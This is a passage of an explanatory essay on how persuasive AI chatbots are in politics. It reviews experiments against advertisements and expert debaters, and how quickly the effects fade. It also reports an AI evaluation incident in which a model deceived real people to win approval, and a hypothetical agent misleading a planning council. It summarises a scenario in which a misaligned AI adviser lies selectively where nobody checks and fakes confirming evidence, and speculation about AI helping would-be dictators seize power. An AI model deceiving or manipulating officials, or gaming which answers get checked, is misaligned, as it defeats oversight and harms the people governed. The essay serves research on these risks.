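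Such training can fail. In a July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a frontier model deceived real people, unprompted, to try to win approval for a change, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The attempt failed. AISI concluded that the model was trying to complete the technical task its testers had set. The testers had switched off some of the usual safety filters. AISI can't yet say when the model understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional.

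In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered the sabotage of decisions within major governments as one possible route to catastrophe. In April, it reported that it didn't believe its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it had little commercial reason to raise the rating.

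The known cases mostly served a narrow task, which is somewhat reassuring because a model trying only to finish its task has no reason to influence who governs. But a narrow task can itself be political. A company might tell an agent to get planning permission for a data centre, and the agent could then mislead the council for the same reason that a model cheats on a hard technical problem. Once it had the permit, it would have no further reason to influence politics, and agents working for rival companies would pursue different outcomes. Many such tasks would add up to a lasting shift in power only if the agents shared a bias or an owner.

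## How well does AI change political views today?

In recent experiments, texting with a chatbot for about ten minutes usually moved people's views several points on a 100-point scale, and chatbots were more persuasive than every group of humans they were tested against. Most of the change faded within months. The experiments measured opinions, stated intentions and small donations, but not votes.

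### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that the power grid should run without human operators. They ask 2,000 people how strongly they agree with the idea on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average answer is 40. A random half talk to a chatbot that argues for the idea. The other half, the control group, talk to a chatbot about cooking. Everyone then answers the question again. If the average is now 52 in the first group and 42 in the control group, the chatbot's effect is 10 points.

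Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed the full 12-point rise to the chatbot. Some of it would have happened anyway, perhaps because of a news story or because people gave the question more thought the second time. Random assignment matters too, because people who choose to discuss the grid with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who don't.

An effect of 10 points is an average change in opinion, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved from 30 to 40 and still be opposed, or a fifth of them might have moved from 20 to 70 while the rest didn't move. Both patterns average 10 points, but only the second would change many votes.

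### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The broadest test so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which tried 19 language models on UK adults. In each conversation, a model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Across all the versions tested, the average effect on participants' views was 9.4 points.

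The preprint of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* reports 76,977 participants, but a correction in February 2026 changed the sample size. Reading notes on the published paper give 42,357. The gap may exist because the larger figure is the sum of the participants in three separate experiments, which would count anyone who joined two of them twice.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they were roughly the same size and OpenAI had only changed their later training. That gap is larger than the researchers' curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

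The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would most change a participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So an actor without much money could build a fairly strong persuader. The method added only 0.6 points on average to models from the leading developers, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

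The chatbot's instructions also made a difference. The researchers compared eight strategies, and the most persuasive was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. This moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that draw on psychology did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

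Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added 0.4 points on average. The researchers tried several methods, including telling the model what the participant thought and why, and training it on data about people's age, gender and party. No method added more than 1 point.

The more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. An automated checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

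The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. In the conspiracy theory experiment by Costello and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4o lost more than half its effect when it had to argue truthfully. This may be because there are plenty of true arguments on both sides of an ordinary policy question but few for a false conspiracy theory.

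### Candidates in real elections

Opinions about a well-known politician should be harder to shift than opinions about an obscure policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this during election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

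The effects were much larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, in samples of 1,530 and 2,118 people. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller experiment, with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The Massachusetts effect may have been larger because most voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. That explanation works less well for Canada and Poland, where the candidates were also national figures. The chatbots' instructions also differed between the experiments.

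Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, which is closer to an actual vote than a rating is. In the US, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Trump supporters also rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris one. A campaign could therefore gain from chatbots that talk only to its own supporters.

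Here too, a chatbot was more persuasive when it could use facts. After a conversation with the standard chatbot for the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, the share of participants who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. This happened even though the chatbots had been told to stay factual, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

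### Comparison with campaign advertisements

Waldron describes the pro-Harris effect as roughly four times that of traditional advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections, but the effects of those advertisements were measured in earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two experiments with a total of 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

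In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state college tuition. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues then measured the share of people who supported the proposal, rather than their average position on an attitude scale. The video raised that share by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

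The experiment was meant to include a second video, against raising the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault participants saw a blank page instead. Chen and colleagues used an earlier study of such an advertisement and adjusted its result to fit their own participants. On that basis, they estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is weaker, but the chatbots again had the larger effect.

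Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive across the two experiments and xAI's Grok the least, though even Grok was more persuasive than the video. But people spent far more time with the chatbots, with a median of seven turns and 614 words in the first experiment, compared with a minute or less for the video. A campaign can also show a short advertisement to someone with no interest in politics, whereas a chatbot conversation requires that person to reply.

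Chen and colleagues reused the instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which told the model to use many facts, but found no overall benefit. The instructions made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Telling a model to use more facts therefore doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, even if supplying many facts often does.

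### Can expert humans do better?

Skilled people are a tougher comparison than advertisements because they can respond to what someone says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with five groups of human persuaders. The study covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its three experiments on attitudes, participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals, talked by text to a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The control group talked to ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

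The researchers recruited three groups of skilled opponents. To find the first, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to persuade strangers, and invited back roughly the best tenth. The second group was 56 debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of preparation on average, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

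| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI system that had beaten them. The tool let them see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by about 1 point, too little to rule out chance. In the table, the AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from their round of the experiment, while the other leads are averages over several rounds. Before coaching, the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points, measured within a single round.

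Even the most persuasive human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI average. The chatbots also got people to switch sides more often. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

These contests took place in writing, between strangers. The canvassers may be more persuasive in person, where people can see their faces and can't leave as easily. The study also didn't include politicians, salespeople, negotiators, or anyone the participants already knew and trusted.

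### The speed limit

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds. The AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as the debaters did.

Under those limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. Participants rated the slowed-down chatbot's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much, and they found it more human. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

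Slowing the chatbot down also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

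It is unclear why more claims would persuade people better. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about what is on it. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, in which case a system that could predict that argument wouldn't need the list.

The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, however. Coaching led debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Each human claim may therefore be more persuasive, and the AI systems may have won by making so many. The study's statistics provide some support for this, but not enough to rule out chance.

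The test conditions may also have exaggerated the gap in speed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs full of facts. The advantage of speed might also largely vanish in a spoken conversation, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second.

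### From opinions to money

People can agree with a proposal in a survey without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with a persuader. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

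Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more. The difference arose partly because more people donated and partly because donors gave larger amounts. The researchers had told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in earlier research.

This makes it harder to argue that chatbots only change survey answers. But the participants were giving away a small sum they had just received, to a cause few people oppose. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. The method that best changes people's views may therefore not be the best way to get them to vote.

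### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the participants. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable when participants received another £1 after about four and a half months.

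Earlier studies had found more persistence because they measured it sooner. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the shift in candidate preference in the US lasted more than a month, based on how much of each person's initial change remained. When they compared the people who had talked to the two chatbots, the remaining difference was about a quarter of the original and too small to distinguish from zero.

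Because the effect fades, timing matters a great deal in politics. At the rate of the 2026 study, a conversation in January that moved somebody 13 points would leave about 2 points by a November election, whereas a conversation the night before might keep nearly its full effect. If a committee or a minister decides the same afternoon, the effect has no time to fade. Barnes's assistant bot depends on users who keep coming back, but these experiments measured what remained after people had stopped talking to the chatbot about the issue. It is still unclear whether repeated conversations add up or only restore an effect that has faded.

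The small remaining effect counts against one sceptical explanation, that participants gave the answer they thought researchers wanted, as sometimes happens in such studies. This could easily inflate a rating made a minute after the conversation, but it is less likely to explain a difference ten months later.

### Why a single message sometimes does as well

Some experiments seem to contradict the idea that conversation makes AI persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message nor turning it into a dialogue was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes the experiments, which involved nearly 3,700 US adults and covered immigration and what schools should teach. One group read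 a paragraph that made the strongest case against their view. Another read a version tailored to their personal details. The other two groups had six-turn conversations with a chatbot, either a debate or a "motivational interview" in which it asked questions to help people persuade themselves. People's views moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the interview was often the least effective method.

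The findings on tailoring hardly conflict. The 0.4-point gain in the UK experiments is so small that a study of this size would probably miss it. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had also found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers.

The disagreement about dialogue is more serious, because the UK experiments found that conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did. But Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were the same in every group, so their conversations changed how people encountered the arguments without adding new ones. In the UK experiments, a chatbot could keep making new claims as long as the participant kept replying. Both results make sense if persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims.

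Sample size may also have mattered. Argyle and colleagues split their participants between two topics and five groups, or about 370 people per group if they divided them evenly. Increasing a 3-point effect by half adds only 1.5 points, which is hard to detect with groups of that size.

This explanation implies that a long written briefing with as many claims as a conversation might work about as well, provided that people read it. None of these studies tested this directly. Most voters wouldn't read such a document, but officials read briefings as part of their job.

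### Paid participants and real voters

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who signed up for online surveys and were paid to take part. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published file of referees' comments on the election study, includes the objection that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than other voters. In a real campaign, the people hardest to persuade might never reply to the chatbot. One referee also worried that strong supporters who move from 100 to 98 give up very little.

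Paid participants may not read carefully, and this could bias the results in either direction. In the 2025 UK experiments, participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, yet conversations averaged seven turns, so many participants seem to have been interested. But *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) discarded 27% of the completed submissions from its first session after quality checks, and it raises the possibility that the remaining participants didn't engage deeply enough to show the full effect of talking to a chatbot. Participants who barely read the messages would make that effect look smaller than it is.

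Vargiu and Nai point out that participants in an experiment usually hear only one side before the survey ends, while voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and newspapers, and can end the chat. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. If both sides used equally good chatbots, some of the influence would cancel out.

People may also trust chatbots less once politicians start arguing about them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on economic misconceptions in which ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Knowing that AI wrote a message does not seem to protect people in the same way. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers' views by 9.7 points on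 average, and labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested did help, perhaps because it told people that the chatbot might be selecting information to persuade them.

The experiments are also a poor match for the ministry official. The official knows the subject and has a professional duty to get it right, which should make persuasion harder. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But the official also isn't expecting an argument and has had a year of good advice from the same system, which should make persuasion easier. None of these studies gave a chatbot that long to build trust.

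There is little field evidence from the 2026 elections on how much AI changed votes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Their sources include an NPR story from July 2026 and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports are good evidence that campaigns have started using the technology, but not of how many votes it changed, because a candidate may win or lose for many other reasons.

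A campaign could test a chatbot's effect on voters by choosing at random which ones it messages. In the US, public records show who voted, so researchers could measure the effect on turnout directly, but ballots are secret, so they would have to ask people whom they voted for. Their average would also have to include everyone who was sent a message, even those who ignored it. If one voter in twenty replied and the chatbot moved each of them by 10 points, the average effect across all the voters it contacted would be half a point.

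## How much more persuasive could a superintelligence become?

The chatbots in these experiments fall far short of a superintelligence. People who expect a superintelligence to be "superpersuasive" may mean any of three things:

1. It could beat expert human persuaders in a short conversation.
2. It could move most people to a conclusion that is surprising but believable.
3. It could convince anyone of anything.

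Existing systems are already more persuasive than experts in short written conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of their human groups would exceed the AI average. But an advantage of a few points, most of which fades within months, wouldn't by itself give a system control over a government.

Nobody has shown that AI can convince every person of whatever it chooses, and one reason to doubt it is that voters can resolve to vote no whatever they hear. If they stick to that, no argument will change their vote. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum, points to people who developed delusions after long exchanges with chatbots, and in some cases wrecked their lives, and concludes that existing AI can "hack" humans. These cases suggest that some people can come to believe something false, but they don't show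 that a system can choose both the person and the belief. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes notes that brain damage can leave people convinced that they don't exist or that impostors have replaced their family, but that it seems much harder to give someone a specific false belief. She suspects that beliefs about whom to trust may be easier to manipulate, which could be part of how cults work.

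The ability that matters most for political manipulation is moving people to surprising but believable conclusions. A system doesn't need to be able to convince any person of any claim. The energy ministry official, for example, only had to believe that a foreign regulator had tested some software, which is something regulators do. A system may not even need to persuade most people if it can reach the few who decide. The evidence about this ability is mostly indirect and consists of short experiments, arguments from evolution and history, and what we know about how people treat advisers.

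### Why there might be a ceiling

Natural selection should have favoured listeners who consider whether a claim fits what they know, whether the speaker has been right before, and whether the speaker stands to gain. Believing everything would have made people easy to exploit, and they would have missed useful warnings if they believed nothing. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defends a view like this in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than most of us think.

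Barnes, who also makes the evolutionary argument, adds that attempts to find an easy way to manipulate people, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success. She suspects, though, that MKUltra was badly run. Political loyalties also change slowly. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the money campaigns spent on them.

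Advertising provides a small test of this resistance. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that people preferred AI-written advertisements to human-written ones by 18.2 percentage points overall. The advantage was larger when the advertisements appealed to authority or to what other people were doing, but it disappeared when they claimed that a product was scarce. The study attributes this to people recognising scarcity as a sales tactic and becoming sceptical, so that better writing doesn't help.

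The evolutionary argument is strongest when the speaker is a stranger with an obvious motive. It is weaker when a system makes a once-reliable cue unreliable. For most of history, a speaker who could produce dozens of relevant facts on demand had probably studied the subject, so it made sense to listen. A chatbot can produce such facts for either side of a question. The argument also implies that people have good reason to trust a source that has often been right, and a system could build up such a record and then exploit that trust.

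Reading speed also limits how persuasive an AI can be. When Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the AI to about a third of its usual 37 claims per conversation, its effect fell by 4.2 points. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as their results roughly suggest, gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims per conversation. At the AI's usual density, these would fill nearly 6,000 words, which a typical adult would need about 25 minutes to read. Gaining a further 4.2 points would raise the total reading time to well over an hour. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows why a superintelligence couldn't keep gaining influence just by writing more, and would have to choose better claims.

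A superintelligence would also have to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon doubts that AI will swing elections in the near future, partly because attention is scarce and people are sceptical of political messages. He also expects people to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with newspapers. These are good reasons to doubt that a campaign could win over millions of uninterested voters, but they apply much less to an assistant that an official chooses to consult every morning.

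### Do larger models approach a limit?

Making language models larger seems to bring diminishing gains in persuasiveness. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 short political messages written by 24 models on 25,982 US adults. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was about 2.9 points more persuasive, so each further gain of that size required another tenfold increase. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that argued for the assigned side. The best models already did this perfectly, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon, at roughly 12 points.

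They warned that the ceiling might be higher for models trained specifically to persuade, and their forecast didn't cover conversations. In the 2026 contests, which were conversations, the AI systems averaged 13.9 points across the first two experiments. The two studies used different issues in different countries, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But the ceiling could be higher for conversations than for messages, and higher still for a year of daily advice than for a ten-minute conversation.

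Size looks even less important among the leading commercial models. In the UK experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness for models that companies had trained with their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which were probably larger. Across all the models, persuasiveness rose by an average of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Even at that rate, a gain of 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power.

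A superintelligence that was just a bigger version of these chatbots would therefore probably not be vastly more persuasive in a short conversation. But a superintelligence would by definition be much better at planning and understanding people, and the curves don't show how much more persuasive those abilities would make it. The models in these studies talked to a stranger for a few minutes and had little opportunity to use such abilities.

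### Persuading people against their own interests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that skilled humans are already near the limit of what is possible at some tasks. These tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that nobody can avoid some mistakes because the outcome is partly random. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

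Narayanan and Kapoor stress self-interest because participants in most persuasion tests lose little or nothing by being persuaded. They discuss an evaluation in which some participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity, and point out that people often donate voluntarily. For the same reason, Claude's success in raising donations from a £1 bonus doesn't refute their prediction.

The contest with elite debaters is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They say that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, but the AI systems lost their lead when they had to write at a human pace and length. Still, the resulting tie is what we would expect if human experts are already close to the best anyone can do with a given number of words. They admit that their prediction is imprecise about minor human limitations, such as limited patience. If slow typing is one of these limitations, the contest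 is hardly evidence against their prediction.

Even if they are right, people may make harmful political decisions that they believe are in their interests. The energy ministry official thought the contract was good for the ministry. A minister might really benefit from a popular decision that harms someone else ten years later. Human fraudsters already talk people out of their savings, so a system only as persuasive as a trained fraudster could do a lot of damage if thousands of officials relied on it.

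In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI capabilities. A minister who has been won over still needs a budget, staff and perhaps a vote in parliament to act. Getting these slows a persuader down, but less than waiting for trial results slows down a drug company, because a persuader can also try to win over the people causing the delay.

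They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. It is easy to verify whether someone's answer to a survey question has changed, but holding a political coalition together for two years is a much more open-ended task. If the gap persists, AI systems could become excellent in conversation while remaining poor at politics.

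### An adviser who is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another forum essay, argues that people are wrong to picture extreme persuasion as a salesman's pitch, which a sensible person resists. The essay instead describes a busy politician whose AI adviser has been right many times. The politician once dismissed the adviser's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

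Now the AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has often been absent. A think tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents send angry emails about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. All this apparent confirmation comes from the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence against the accusation, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find.

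The essay says that an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", but doesn't claim that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. A simple probability calculation shows why trust in an AI might work this way. Suppose a politician thinks 2% of advisers are disloyal and, based on the AI's record, expects it to accuse 90% of disloyal advisers and 1% of loyal ones. Out of 10,000 advisers, it would correctly accuse 180 and wrongly accuse 98, so the politician should think an accusation is about 65% likely to be true.

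The chief of staff's remark and the think tank report make the politician more confident in the accusation. If each seems ten times more likely if the accusation is true than if it is false, and the politician wrongly treats them as independent of the AI, the probability rises above 99%. But if the accusation had initially seemed to have a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the same evidence would leave it below 1%. So a trusted adviser can make an unlikely claim seem almost certain and still fail with an absurd one. A system could try to lead people to the absurd claim through a series of believable steps, though each step would give them another chance to notice something wrong.

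The politician's calculation is correct, but it assumes that the AI is as reliable about disloyal advisers as it has been about everything else. That is reasonable if the AI's mistakes are honest, but not if it answers honestly whenever someone could check and lies about a few important things when nobody can. Such an AI would get every checkable question right, and so would an honest one. If the politician initially thought there was a 10% chance that the AI was dishonest in this way, a thousand correct answers to checkable questions should leave that estimate at 10%.

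Correct answers to checkable questions are therefore good evidence that a system is competent, but not that it is honest about everything else. They would be better evidence of honesty if the system couldn't tell which answers people were going to check. If a system lied on a random 2% of questions, 200 random checks would have more than a 98% chance of including at least one lie. But a superintelligence might be very good at guessing which answers nobody would check.

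People probably extend trust further than this logic allows. Most patients can't check a diagnosis, so they judge doctors partly on things they can observe, such as whether earlier treatments worked. With human professionals, we also rely on reputations, legal penalties and second opinions, and we tend to trust each professional only in their own field. An AI system that gives good advice on medicine, tax and train times may not trigger that caution, because it has no obvious specialty. This is a guess, and the short experiments with strangers can't test it.

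Officials would also have practical reasons not to be too suspicious. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people who distrust a very capable AI will be slower than those who trust it, and will lose out as a result. This seems plausible, because checking everything the AI says slows a ministry down every day, and one that skips the checks may do better for years before a lie harms it.

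The argument also has weak points. The essay deliberately considers a pessimistic case, in which it is hard to train AI to do what developers want, different AI systems cooperate, and nobody has put safeguards in place. The story is convincing largely because nearly everything the politician sees has passed through the AI. The plot might fail if the politician phoned the accused adviser or asked someone who hadn't used the AI.

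The essay argues that other people's objections probably wouldn't rescue the politician, and cites tobacco executives who kept claiming that smoking was safe. But internal documents later revealed that tobacco companies knew a great deal about the dangers, so this is a poor example of sincere error. It fits better with the idea that people defend claims that benefit them than with the idea that they can't recognise the truth.

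A dishonest adviser would also have to use its influence sparingly. If each lie had a 10% chance of discovery, people would have about a 52% chance of discovering at least one of seven lies. The adviser couldn't control everything a government did, but it might still get away with one or two lies about decisions that are hard to reverse.

Much of this is compatible with the evolutionary argument. If people evolved to trust sources that have been right before, they should resist a stranger's brilliant speech and accept a surprising statement from a proven adviser. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people's caution would return once the stakes were high.

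### What historical leaders can tell us

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to be much more persuasive than the best human politicians. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler all took over states using only human abilities, so an AI could choose ambitious people and help them do the same. The essay adds that twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, which would be enough power for an AI that planned to get rid of humans later.

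The essay grew out of a debate in which a friend objected that there is mostly an "efficient market for power". The friend argued that a hacker can take over a computer within a minute, but that people notice strange events and push back. A related objection is that leaders such as Lenin were lucky to live in times of crisis. The essay replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could also wait for one. It adds that an open hunger for power is rare in the general population but common among dictators, which would be a strange coincidence if they succeeded only through luck.

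That is a good reason to think that ambition and skill matter, but it doesn't show that they are enough. In an imaginary country with 50 million adults, 5,000 have a dictator's ambition and ruthlessness. Once in a generation someone seizes power, and nine times out of ten it is one of the 5,000. An adult with these traits is about 90,000 times more likely to become dictator than an adult without them, but still has only about a 0.02% chance. If we study only the winners, we see the traits almost every time and miss the thousands of people who had them and failed.

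According to the essay, most people with such ambitions fail, but an AI could back many candidates and concentrate on those who make progress. In the imaginary country, backing 500 of the 5,000 at random would give it a 9% chance of backing the winner. It could do better by choosing well and helping its candidates, but they would be competing with each other.

Successful dictators didn't rely on persuasion alone. Napoleon had soldiers and the Bolsheviks had armed supporters. The German parliament voted Hitler sweeping powers in 1933, but the government had already locked up many of his opponents, and storm troopers surrounded the building during the vote. The German vote shows that a parliament can vote away its own power, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could achieve this through influence alone.

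It is also unclear how much of these leaders' success came from unusual skill at changing minds. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuasive ability varied little within their groups of human persuaders. The typical standard deviation was 0.7 points, meaning that about two-thirds of a group would be within 0.7 points of its average. But there may be extraordinary persuaders whose talents don't show up in a text conversation. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* commented that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words. Another replied that AI can already generate pictures, video and sound, and could recruit charismatic people to help.

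A slight advantage in persuasion might be enough to win a close contest, but only if the other side lacks it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every party had an equally persuasive system, the company supplying the systems could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

### Measurements that would separate the views

Researchers could repeat the contest against elite debaters with each new generation of AI, limiting each system to a human's speed and message length. If later systems only tie with the debaters, as the 2026 systems did, that would support the idea that human experts are close to the limit of how persuasive a given number of words can be. If later systems win by a growing margin, they must be choosing better words, and the earlier tie would seem to reflect the limits of the older models.

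Testing the trusted-adviser argument would require a longer experiment. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to use an accurate AI assistant for a day, a month or six months. The assistant would then recommend one of two savings accounts for £200 of the participant's study earnings, using claims that the participant couldn't check. For half the participants, it would recommend the worse account. Other participants would get the same good or bad advice from trained human advisers they had known for the same lengths of time. Participants would have to consent in advance to possibly misleading advice, which could make them warier than usual. The researchers would repay any losses.

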